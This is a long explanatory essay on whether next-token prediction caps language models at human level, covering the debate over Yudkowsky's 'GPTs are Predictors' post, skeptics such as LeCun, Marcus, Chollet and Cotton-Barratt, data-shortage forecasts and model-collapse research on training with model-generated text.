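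Yudkowsky's critics mainly attacked that inference. He had called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a harder task than being an actual human, and added that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that predicting the internet doesn't cap a model at human level, but he thought the argument was wrong. He argued that the human brain also works partly by predicting its sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that anyone can understand, so humans would already have endless ability if an endlessly difficult task produced it.

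Kulveit pointed out that some people badly want to predict the winning lottery numbers, and would gain a lot from doing so, but this tells an observer almost nothing about how clever they are. What a system learns depends on its design and resources, and it will use those resources where they reduce error most. In the worksheet example, the easiest way to predict the pupil's answer may be to add without carrying, as the pupil does. Kulveit thought the same was often true of other systematic errors, and that random errors were like lottery numbers. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that could assign 20 percent probability to the next nonsense word someone would make up. Kulveit answered that a mind of any imaginable size would have better uses for its resources.

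Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RL from human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs would become much smarter than people in the limit, but doubted that the difficulty of the task meant much before then. He imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program with no mathematical ability can ignore the encrypted message, play at random and still win a third of the time. Christiano suspected that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was easier than doing as well as a human at the human task.

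The dispute continued for years in reviews of the post. One defender of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* held that its critics had misread it as a theory about which of two tasks is harder. On this reading, Yudkowsky was answering people who think that training stops rewarding improvement at human level, and he needed only some examples where it plainly doesn't. How far a given network can get is a separate question. The critic accepted that broad argument but called the specific step invalid. Another reviewer complained that the post claims GPT's task is harder than the task of being a human, then retreats to the safer claim that being human isn't enough to do GPT's task perfectly. The first claim is false if the task of being a human includes everything a more intelligent human would do better.

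The examples refute the claim that the training target gives a model no incentive to exceed human level, but they don't show that any model will get much past it. A network may be unable to learn the remaining patterns, or may need an impossible amount of data and computing power. The average loss also weights every word equally. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A reader cares whether the model knows the country, but the model is scored in the same way for predicting "capital" after "the". It can therefore reduce its loss for a long time through skills that nobody would call intelligence.

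Christiano also asked where a model's useful thinking comes from, a question that the loss cannot settle. One can ask a model to predict how a news story ends, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people use, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, because a model also has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. In the limit, a model would not need to copy anyone, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then.

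A model that reasons mainly by copying human steps has no obvious way to find a kind of reasoning that people have never written down, even though its training would reward it for doing so. This is a better argument for a practical ceiling than the training-target claim. Such a model could still go beyond any one person by combining steps from different fields or by continuing for longer than a person could before tiring.

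### Getting more than ordinary text

Even a perfect predictor would not look superhuman to most of its users. Given the pupil's worksheet, it would write 32, and given the opening of a mediocre essay, it would write a mediocre continuation. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore compatible with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that a perfect predictor, when it samples its answers, does no better on average than the best of its sources. A system can have an ability that never shows when it is run in the usual way. Researchers call the problem of bringing out such abilities elicitation.

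The simplest method is to take the most likely answer every time, which works like a vote. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if they all learned from the same book and are right or wrong together, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. If each is independently right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. A LessWrong commenter in 2022 thought that voting explained the results of Maia, a family of chess programs, each trained on human games at one level of skill. As far as the commenter knew, at least the weaker versions played much better than the people they had learned from. The chess models in *Transcendence* also outplayed the people they had learned from, but this advantage disappeared when they learned from stronger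 players, as one would expect if better players share more of the mistakes they still make.

Voting can't find a move that most players miss. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every human chess game but no computer games. It might model Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, brilliantly and still lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish, because it would have learned how people play. Tom Shlomi answered that text often gives the outcome before the events. If the training games name the winner at the top, a user can write that White wins and let the model fill in White's moves. He thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level.

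A small calculation suggests that the header helps less than this, but that the predictor holds more than the header brings out. Suppose that in some position players choose a weak move 90 percent of the time and win 40 percent of those games. They choose a strong move the other 10 percent of the time and win 80 percent of those. Among the games that White won, the share with the strong move is

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.80}{0.10\times 0.80+0.90\times 0.40}\approx 0.18$$

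With the header, a perfect predictor plays the strong move 18 percent of the time instead of 10, but the weak move is still the most likely. The header makes the strong move 1.8 times as likely and the weak one slightly less likely, so a user who compares the predictions with and without it can choose the move whose probability rose most. This picks the strong move every time, using only predictions about human games. It finds the move that served human players best, which may be much weaker than the one Stockfish would find.

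Titotal agreed that a future GPT might beat the best human this way but still thought the goal of prediction was a handicap, because Stockfish was already far better than any person while GPT, with the same amount of computation, still made illegal moves. This argument about efficiency is strong for chess, where a program can learn directly from winning and losing, but weaker for work that has no such score.

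Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general form of elicitation in March 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. He said one can ask a smart enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and it has a good chance of working this out even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the network would get that insight, and Sutskever replied that it would come from the data of regular people. To predict people well, he argued, a model has to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do. It could then work out how someone would act if they had a combination of traits that no real person has.

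There is something to this, because models do combine features that never occurred together in their training text. But the incentive argument gives it little support. The training loss is an average over the contexts in the data:

$$L=\sum_c f(c)\,L(c)$$

Here *f(c)* is how often a context occurs and *L(c)* is the model's expected loss in it. Writing by a person wiser than anyone who has lived has a frequency of zero, so training never corrects the model's prediction of what that person would write. The prediction depends entirely on how the model generalizes from other people's writing, and a lower loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that it will be correct.

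Predicting text accurately may also mean not producing what the prompt asks for. Another LessWrong commenter suggested in 2022 that a model might produce a real proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, if the prompt announced that a thoroughly verified proof followed. But nobody had proved the hypothesis, so every such announcement in the training text was followed by a failed attempt, a joke or fiction. A model that predicts the web accurately would probably write another of those. It would write a valid proof only if it treated the page as coming from a future in which someone had found one, and if it could also find the proof itself.

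Sutskever qualified his claim, telling Patel that the extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He also expected next-token prediction to go very far, but thought AGI would quite likely take a somewhat different form, probably combining next-token prediction with older ideas.

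## Skeptical researchers and the claim of a plateau, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers at Microsoft who had early access soon reported "sparks" of AGI in it. In April, the survey *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) included the point that human performance on a task isn't an upper bound on a language model's performance. Several well-known researchers rejected this optimism. In their most famous statements, they denied that language models would reach human level at all, though these statements are easily misread as support for a cap at that level.

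### LeCun on text and on errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, stated his position in August 2022, before GPT-4 appeared. In *AI and the limits of language*, he and Browning wrote that a model which learns only from language could never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe", because language leaves out most of what people know. Language is good for naming things and stating how they are related, but bad for conveying an irregular shape or the movements needed to surf a wave. Human readers fill in the rest from experience. A model has only the words, they argued, so it understands a subject like a student who has picked up the jargon. Their example was a system that can explain long division but can't do it.

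LeCun (2024) later quantified this in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, by comparing a language model's training data with what a small child sees. The model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much as the model.

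LeCun made the same comparison that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman suggested that language is already compressed and may hold much more knowledge per byte than vision does. LeCun answered that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though a simulated one would do, and that people plan physical tasks using mental models that have little to do with words. Fridman's objection is a good one, because much of what reaches a child's eyes is repetition, and children who are born blind receive almost no visual input but still learn to reason. LeCun's argument is stronger on the kind of information that text lacks, although that information matters more for physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, than for proving a theorem. When Fridman asked whether a model could build an understanding of the world by predicting words, LeCun said "most probably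 no", which is much more cautious than the line about the heat death of the universe.

His other argument was about errors. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

Janus had used the same arithmetic to show how steady progress on single steps could make long tasks possible, but LeCun concluded from it that models which write one token after another are "doomed" without a major redesign. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

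The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no error can be undone. If a model instead goes wrong 1 percent of the time when it is on track and recovers 10 percent of the time when it is off track, the share of time it spends on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 percent, however long the answer gets. LeCun's formula is the special case in which the chance of recovery is zero. Nothing in next-token prediction prevents models from noticing and repairing their own mistakes, though in early 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that they could do so reliably.

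Neither argument depends on who wrote the text. Text by writers far more intelligent than any human would also leave out what a wave feels like, and a model imitating them would still make errors that add up. Both arguments put the limit below human level, and LeCun said in the lecture that such models cannot approach human-level intelligence. He also said that machines will eventually surpass people in all domains. He expected this to come from systems that learn from video and other sensory input how actions change the world, and then plan by predicting the results of possible actions. Unlike Silver and Sutton, he didn't expect these systems to learn mainly through RL, and advised using it only to correct them when their plans failed.

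### Marcus and diminishing returns

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that the scaling laws, the formulas relating a model's loss to its size and data, are observed patterns that could stop holding, and that they measure word prediction rather than comprehension. In April 2024 he wrote that there was evidence of diminishing returns. GPT-4 had been a large advance on GPT-3, but a year later several companies had models of about the same quality as GPT-4 and none had a clearly better one. That November, after press reports that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped, he declared that the diminishing returns had been confirmed.

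Nobody disputed that returns diminish in the sense that, by the Chinchilla formula, halving the divergence takes about a hundred times the computing power. The disagreement was about how much practical benefit each halving brings, which the formula doesn't predict. The clustering of competitors' models around GPT-4's level was weak evidence of a plateau, because it would also have happened if competitors had only just acquired as much computing power as OpenAI had used. GPT-4's level is also not human level, so a plateau there would have supported the subhuman claim without showing whether a model that got further would stop at human level.

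Marcus came closer to the imitation objection in a 2023 paper that described models as working on "fossilized" outputs of human language. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) quotes this and describes the sceptics' view as being that models will approximate existing human knowledge ever more closely without another leap in quality. The first of its two replies is that training on a simple goal can produce abilities that nobody planned. In 2017, Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that it had also learned to tell angry reviews from happy ones, because this helped it predict. This shows that prediction can teach a model more than spelling, but it doesn't show that a model can exceed human level, since most people can also recognise an angry review.

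The second reply, which bears directly on whether imitation caps models, was that developers had been adjusting their models with reinforcement learning since ChatGPT, so the models were no longer pure predictors of internet text. The magazine also recognized the weakness of relying on human ratings for this training. It asked whether quantum mechanics had matched anyone's preferences about the nature of reality, and suggested that models would need some other source of feedback to advance human knowledge.

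Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case for a plateau in *AI Scaling Myths* (June 2024). They pointed out that scaling laws predict loss, but users care about the new abilities that have appeared as models grew, and no law governs those. They argued that if models can do only the kinds of task in their training text, more text will stop helping once it contains no new kinds. They thought the evidence was incomplete but leaned towards the view that models are limited in this way, and they saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

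Arora and Goyal's theory of skills suggests a reply to the claim that language models only repeat tasks from their training text. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose four skills from a list of 10,000, which is forty times the number of tokens in LeCun's estimate of a training set. A model that can handle most of these combinations can't have seen them all, so it must be doing more than repeating. However, people already had all the skills being combined.

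### Chollet on unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought high scores on familiar tasks were weak evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. By this definition, a model could beat every human at every exam without being intelligent, if it had trained on enough similar exams.

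Chollet's test for this, ARC, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old ones helps little. In June 2024 he helped launch a prize of more than a million dollars for solving ARC. At the time, language models that answered the puzzles directly got fewer than one in ten right, while ordinary people found most of them easy. Chollet explained the gap by comparing a language model to a store of small programs learned from its training data, with larger models having larger stores. He argued that a model can find the right program for a familiar problem and blend it with similar ones, but can't put together a new program for a problem unlike any it has seen.

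Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied within days by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle. Software discarded the programs that failed on the examples, and the remaining ones solved about half of the puzzles in the public test set, where the previous best had been about a third. The result counts against a strict reading of Chollet, since GPT-4o must have proposed correct programs for puzzles it had probably never seen. But it needed thousands of guesses and outside software to check each one. Chollet could accept the result, since he had long argued for combining neural networks with a search through programs. The result also fits the imitation-only claim, because the method relied on a check that imitation did not supply.

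### Knowledge outside the data

Other skeptics accepted that models might learn everything in the text but questioned where anything new would come from. In 2023 the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that a language model is a cultural technology, like writing or print, which passes on what people have already found out. They argued that such a model imitates what others say or do, whereas children also try to find out what is true by forming ideas about how things work and testing them.

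The best-known part of their work is the experiment on new uses for everyday objects. One question was how to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object people most associate with a compass, but a teapot is the better choice because it has a round base to trace. Children chose the useful object about 85 percent of the time, the best language model about 75 percent, and the weakest below 10 percent. These results are poor evidence of a basic difference between children and machines, because the best model came close to the children and human text does include the fact that teapots are round.

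The theoretical argument is stronger, and it is a form of the missing-knowledge claim. A child can find out which blocks set off a machine by putting them on it one at a time, but a model that only reads has to rely on someone else having tried. This limit applies to any learner that cannot experiment, including a person who can only read, and it disappears once a model can run its own tests.

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, called current language models "closed-scope" systems. They don't seem narrow because they can do a broader range of tasks than any one person, but that range stays within what the internet contained when developers trained them. Nobody a hundred years ago knew how to do many of those tasks, and he expected the internet in fifty years to contain things nobody could yet imagine. A model trained in 1923 on everything written by then would have been a good test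 of this argument. Goertzel also expected that a machine able to match people in every respect would far exceed them in many, so he saw no general ceiling at human level.

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg imagined a language model trained in 1633 on every existing text, and asked how it would respond to Galileo's view that the Earth moves round the Sun. Most of those texts would have contradicted him. Felin and Holweg argued that models rely on past data and treat what is common in it as likely to be true, while people can hold a belief that the existing evidence seems to contradict and then look for new evidence. Their main example was powered flight. Eminent scientists thought it was impossible or a long way off, but the Wright brothers broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering and solved each part.

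The 1633 example has the same structure as the Canberra example. A model that repeats the majority view would side against Galileo, but its training text would also include Galileo's own arguments and Kepler's planetary tables. A model that could weigh them might reach a different answer if asked to predict where Mars would be next year. The Wrights needed more than a theory. They found that published figures for lift were unreliable and built a wind tunnel to measure it themselves. If they had been able to read but not experiment, they probably would not have flown.

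The philosopher Toby Ord gave the most exact version of the argument in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (September 2024). Interpolation estimates a value between known points, and extrapolation estimates one beyond them. Ord added a third kind of generalisation, hyperpolation, for points that lie in a direction along which the data do not vary.

Suppose all the data lie on a line, where *y* = 0, and at every point the value is *x*². Estimating the value at *x* = 1.5 from those at 1 and 2 is interpolation, and estimating it at *x* = 10 is extrapolation. Hyperpolation means estimating it at a point off the line, such as *x* = 3, *y* = 2. At least three simple formulas fit the data perfectly:

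| Formula | Value on the line (*y* = 0) | Value at *x* = 3, *y* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² | *x*² | 9 |
| *x*² + *y*² | *x*² | 13 |
| *x*² − *y*² | *x*² | 5 |

Choosing between them requires something other than more data from the line, such as a preference for symmetry. Ord thought that creative work in art and science often involves this kind of step, and he linked current systems' lack of creativity to their limited ability to take it.

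This makes the missing-knowledge claim testable, at least for functions. It doesn't by itself separate people from machines, since people can't get the answer from the line either. They need a principle for choosing, and a model might learn such principles from the many examples of people using them. It is also hard to say which ideas lie off the line when the data are all human writing.

Heninger had drafted a similar argument before Ord's paper appeared. In *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (2024), he noted a gap in Ord's argument. In most of Ord's examples the extra dimension is given, while an inventor has to discover that there is one. Heninger compared the ideas one can reach to the span of a set of vectors, which is everything that can be made by scaling them and adding them together. He claimed that neural networks only recombine what they start with, while people sometimes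 add an idea that no recombination could reach. He would be surprised if, by 2050, an AI fitted to classical physics invented quantum mechanics, or an image model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism.

The comparison with vectors fails because each layer of a network applies a nonlinear function as well as scaling and adding its inputs. Scaling and adding alone would keep the output within the span of the inputs, but the nonlinear function lets a network approximate, for example, the product of two inputs, which no weighted sum of them gives. "Recombination" must then mean something looser, and it is hard to say what it excludes. Heninger saw part of this problem. Chess programs have found strategies new to grandmasters, and he counts these as recombinations of known moves, discovered by searching through many of them.

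He answered that some sets are too large to search. In Nicaragua, a few hundred deaf children who had never had a full language came together at a new school from 1977, and within a decade they had created a sign language with its own grammar. They cannot have tried every possible gesture in that time. This is a good example of something text imitation does not obviously explain, but evolution had shaped the children's brains over millions of years, so most of the search happened before they met.

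### What Cowen said

The economist Tyler Cowen also doubted that larger models would keep becoming more useful, but for a reason unrelated to imitation. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2024 that he wasn't sure one could "just turn up the dial on smarts" and have a model reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. He suggested that some problems might have no answer, because "maybe the universe isn't that legible". He deferred to others on the technical question of whether scaling would keep working, but said it would seem weird to him if it just stopped.

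Patel objected that billions of AI copies could make up for discoveries becoming harder. Cowen agreed that the copies would make more progress, and he expected large productivity gains. But he thought that past some point the number of copies would matter less than the quality of the best system and how well it fitted into institutions with their own bottlenecks. He expected change at about the pace of the early twentieth century. In *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast with Tyler Cowen*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that these predictions made sense only if AI progress at least partly fizzled out.

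Cowen's argument is about how much of the universe can be understood, not about what a model can learn from human text. If parts of the universe are beyond understanding, they are beyond any mind, whatever its training. His ceiling would be at human level only if people had already understood nearly everything that can be understood, and he suggested this might be true of fundamental physics and perhaps much else.

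### A ceiling by default

The version of the objection that deserves the most attention is in *On the future of language models* (December 2023) by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who takes the danger of advanced AI seriously. He expected progress to slow somewhere near the best human performance in skills that a model gets by emulating people. A base model gets better at legal advice by getting better at writing what a lawyer would write, and it runs out of room to improve as it gets close to that. For such skills, he rejected the common argument that there is nothing special about human ability, so a technology that approaches it quickly will probably pass it quickly. He called it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far superhuman range.

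He did not base this on the training-target claim. He distinguished a perfect predictor of human writing from the best model anyone could train with all existing text and realistic computing power, and from the models companies have actually built. He accepted that the perfect predictor would be extremely powerful and might contain more knowledge about the world than humanity has. It could identify, for instance, which new scientific theories were plausible next steps. But it would not reveal the science of a very distant future, because a page describing radically new technology is more likely to be fiction.

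No real model could be a perfect predictor. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a text that asks for the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. A perfect predictor would usually get it right, but he expected even the best trainable model to get it wrong almost every time if it had to answer in a single pass through its layers. Existing models fall short of the best trainable one, and he compared them to a large workforce of slightly drunk experts.

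He limited the argument to what a model has learned from people, such as law or strategy, and excluded abilities that belong to the learning process, such as how well it picks up a language or generalises a pattern. Nobody demonstrates those abilities for the model to copy, so they could improve past human level without slowing down.

A commenter on the post took this point further. The same type of network, trained on a weather station's output converted into tokens, will learn to predict the next reading, and its accuracy will not depend on how well people predict the weather. The same is true for server logs and DNA sequences. Whatever holds a model near human level must therefore come from the data, since nothing in the architecture or the training method is tied to that level.

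This reply is correct, and it also shows which part of Cotton-Barratt's argument still holds. Suppose a newspaper archive prints a forecast every morning and the measured rainfall the next day. Training a model to predict the forecast rewards it for matching the forecaster, mistakes included, but training it to predict the rainfall rewards accuracy about the weather itself, so the model can keep improving after it surpasses the forecaster. Ordinary text contains both kinds of material, because authors also report facts they did not choose, such as sports results and share prices. Legal advice and business plans, however, rarely come with a reliable record of how they turned out. Imitation can therefore take a model past human level where text records outcomes, but is likely to slow down near human level where text records only opinions, which is still a serious limit for many of the skills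 that people pay for.

Cotton-Barratt's position is an imitation-only claim, because he thought two other methods could take language models to superintelligence. One was to train them on a measure of success. He expected this to work early for software, where success is easy to check, and much later for tasks like building a profitable company. The other was to give them time to reflect. People's considered answers are often better than their first ones, so a model whose quick answers are at human level might exceed that level if it could think for long enough. Without some further step, though, reflection might take it only to the level of a group of people working slowly and carefully.

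Some readers of Mowshowitz's post on Cowen argued for a similar "soft cap", beyond which progress is possible but much harder. A twelve-year-old can learn calculus far more easily than someone could invent it, and one commenter thought AI would likewise find it harder to discover new abilities than to copy existing ones. Another reader cited Sutskever's argument that a good enough predictor could work out what a wiser person would do. The commenter replied that developers try so hard to obtain human text because people have already observed the world and compressed what they found. To go further, a model would have to observe the world itself, which is slower and more expensive. The commenter accepted that large numbers of AI researchers would eventually surpass human ability, but expected the cap to prevent a sudden leap.

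Cotton-Barratt also expected a relatively slow transition, with several years of major change before anything truly wild, but he did not consider this especially safe. Developers could have a model reflect at length, train the next model on the improved answers and repeat. He assumed that GPT-4's training text came to a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) and that generating as much with GPT-4 would cost around $10 billion at commercial prices. After allowing for cheaper production, more expensive reflection and the likelihood that only some of the text needed replacing, he guessed that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. His petabyte assumption may be far too high, since LeCun's figure for a typical training set is a fiftieth of that. If each round was worth years or decades of human progress in how to think, he wrote, this "slow, boring" method could deliver centuries of it in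 a year. The method would work only if a model can learn something from text written by another model, contrary to the recycling claim.

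## Training on model output: model collapse and the answers to it, 2023 to 2026

Cotton-Barratt was interested in training on model output because it might improve how models think, while developers were interested because they might run out of human text.

### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when language models would have used all the public text that people have written. In their 2024 revision, they estimated that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Developers can discard the low-quality 60 to 90 percent without much loss. Training on the rest several times has roughly the effect of having three to five times as much of it. Together, these adjustments leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

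The largest training sets of the time had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues gave 2028 as the median date for using the whole stock, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train models on more text than is optimal for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this could bring the date forward by a year or so.

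Hiring writers would not solve the shortage. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues considered model output one of the most promising ways to overcome the shortage, though it had worked mainly where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. They also thought models would probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it, which is close to the missing-knowledge claim.

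Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, made the data shortage famous in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing while data does not, since "we have but one internet", and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. The Decoder pointed out that data, unlike oil, can be copied, and suggested that models instead run out of knowledge to extract from it.

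Sutskever expected AI to keep advancing and to reach superintelligence. According to a press report reposted by Low (2024), he added that existing data could still take AI further. The published outline of *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver* (2024) lists agents and synthetic data (training data produced by models) under the future of AI. His claim was about one method of training, not about human level.

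The shortage became part of the imitation objection through the recycling claim. If human text runs out, the only other large supply of text comes from models, and they learned from human text in the first place. Let *K* be what people know, *H* the text they wrote and *S* the text written by a model trained on *H*. Since *S* depends on *K* only through *H*, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(K;S)\;\le\; I(K;H)$$

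where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Research on model collapse then suggested that the position was even worse than this limit implies, because each round of copying would lose something.

### Why repeated copying loses information

The simplest case is a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights fairly well. Draw *n* values from the curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Then throw the old data away, draw *n* values from the new curve, and repeat. The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so each fitted curve is on average a little too narrow. After *k* generations the expected variance is

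$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

With *n* = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 percent each generation. About 37 percent of the original variance is left after 100 generations and less than 1 percent after 500.

Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they compute the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove that the curve still collapses, with its variance tending to zero with probability 1. For example, if a number rises or falls by half each round with equal chance, its average doesn't change, but one rise and one fall multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Most runs therefore shrink toward zero, while a few very large ones keep the average constant.

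Words disappear in a similar way, starting with the rare ones. If a word doesn't appear in one generation's text, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it never returns. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how fast this happens when models learn only the frequencies of single words. By its formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten generations, while one that occurs a hundred times is almost certain to survive. For the normal distribution, the spread vanishes after roughly *n* generations, where *n* is the number of samples in each generation.

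Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting "takes a long time", at least in such simple cases, because real training sets are so large. But they assume that every model fits its data nearly as well as possible. Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit. Language models have both problems, so they could degrade much faster than the formulas imply.

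### The collapse experiments

Shumailov and colleagues reported their results in a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), and published them in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations.

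When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28, or about half a bit per token. When they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original text at every generation, performance fell only slightly. Even the degraded models did much better than the model before fine-tuning, which had a perplexity of 115. The decline is more obvious in the samples than in the perplexity. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, with some muddled dates, but by the ninth generation the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

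The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Each dataset therefore left out much of the unusual text before the next model trained on it, which probably made the decline faster. The wording of the main claim changed between versions. The preprint's abstract attributes irreversible defects to "use of model-generated content in training", whereas the *Nature* abstract attributes them to "indiscriminate use". The second wording fits the experiment, in which nobody checked or selected the generated text.

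Alemohammad, Baraniuk and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found a similar decline in image generators. They compared three training loops, which Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes. In the first, each new model learned only from images made by earlier models. The second added a fixed set of real photographs, and the third added new real photographs in each generation. They also varied whether the generators favoured better-looking images at the expense of variety. Without enough new real data in each generation, either the quality or the diversity of the images fell noticeably within a few generations. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

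### Keeping the old data

In most of these experiments, new data replaced old data. On the internet, the text people wrote before 2023 remains available, and model output is added to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this changes the result.

Their mathematical case is linear regression, in which a model learns a straight-line relation between *d* input variables and an output. The first model learns from *T* real examples. Each later model learns from outputs that the model before it produced, with fresh random noise of variance σ² added. If new data replace old data, the expected error of the *n*th model is

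$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

and if every dataset is kept, including the real one, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The noise added in round *i* affects only 1/*i* of the accumulated data. Because the error is squared, that noise's contribution shrinks to 1/*i*², and the sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the datasets are as large as the accumulated ones but contain only the latest model's output. The table shows the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

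| What each new model learns from | 10th model | 100th model | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output, same amount each time | 10 | 100 | None |
| The latest model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| The real data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

By the hundredth model, only 1 percent of the accumulated data is real, yet the error has almost stopped growing. The last row does not refute the recycling claim, however, because accumulation in this setting prevents collapse but still leaves every later model somewhat worse than the first.

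The experiments with language models came out slightly better. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Test loss rose from generation to generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Models with accumulated data also trained for more steps, which may explain the fall. In a model that generated faces, error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all the "real" stories in the language experiment. Small models learned to write coherent English from them, so model output can be good training material when it comes from a more able model.

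Elvis Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, several of them at Meta, reached more pessimistic conclusions in two 2024 papers. *A Tale of Tails* treats collapse as a change in the scaling laws, in which extra data help less and models can lose skills as synthetic text enters the training set. *Strong Model Collapse* proves, for a type of regression, that enlarging the training set can stop improving performance even when as little as 1 percent of the data is synthetic. Larger models can make the effect worse, although extremely large ones may reduce it.

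Even such a small share can matter. Suppose 99 percent of a surveyor's readings have only random errors, and 1 percent come from an instrument that reads 10 centimetres too high. Taking more readings cancels out the random errors, but the average stays a tenth of a centimetre too high. The remaining error is tiny in this example. The theorem similarly establishes that unfiltered synthetic data can eventually stop progress, but the point where that happens depends on how much synthetic data there is and how far it differs from the real data.

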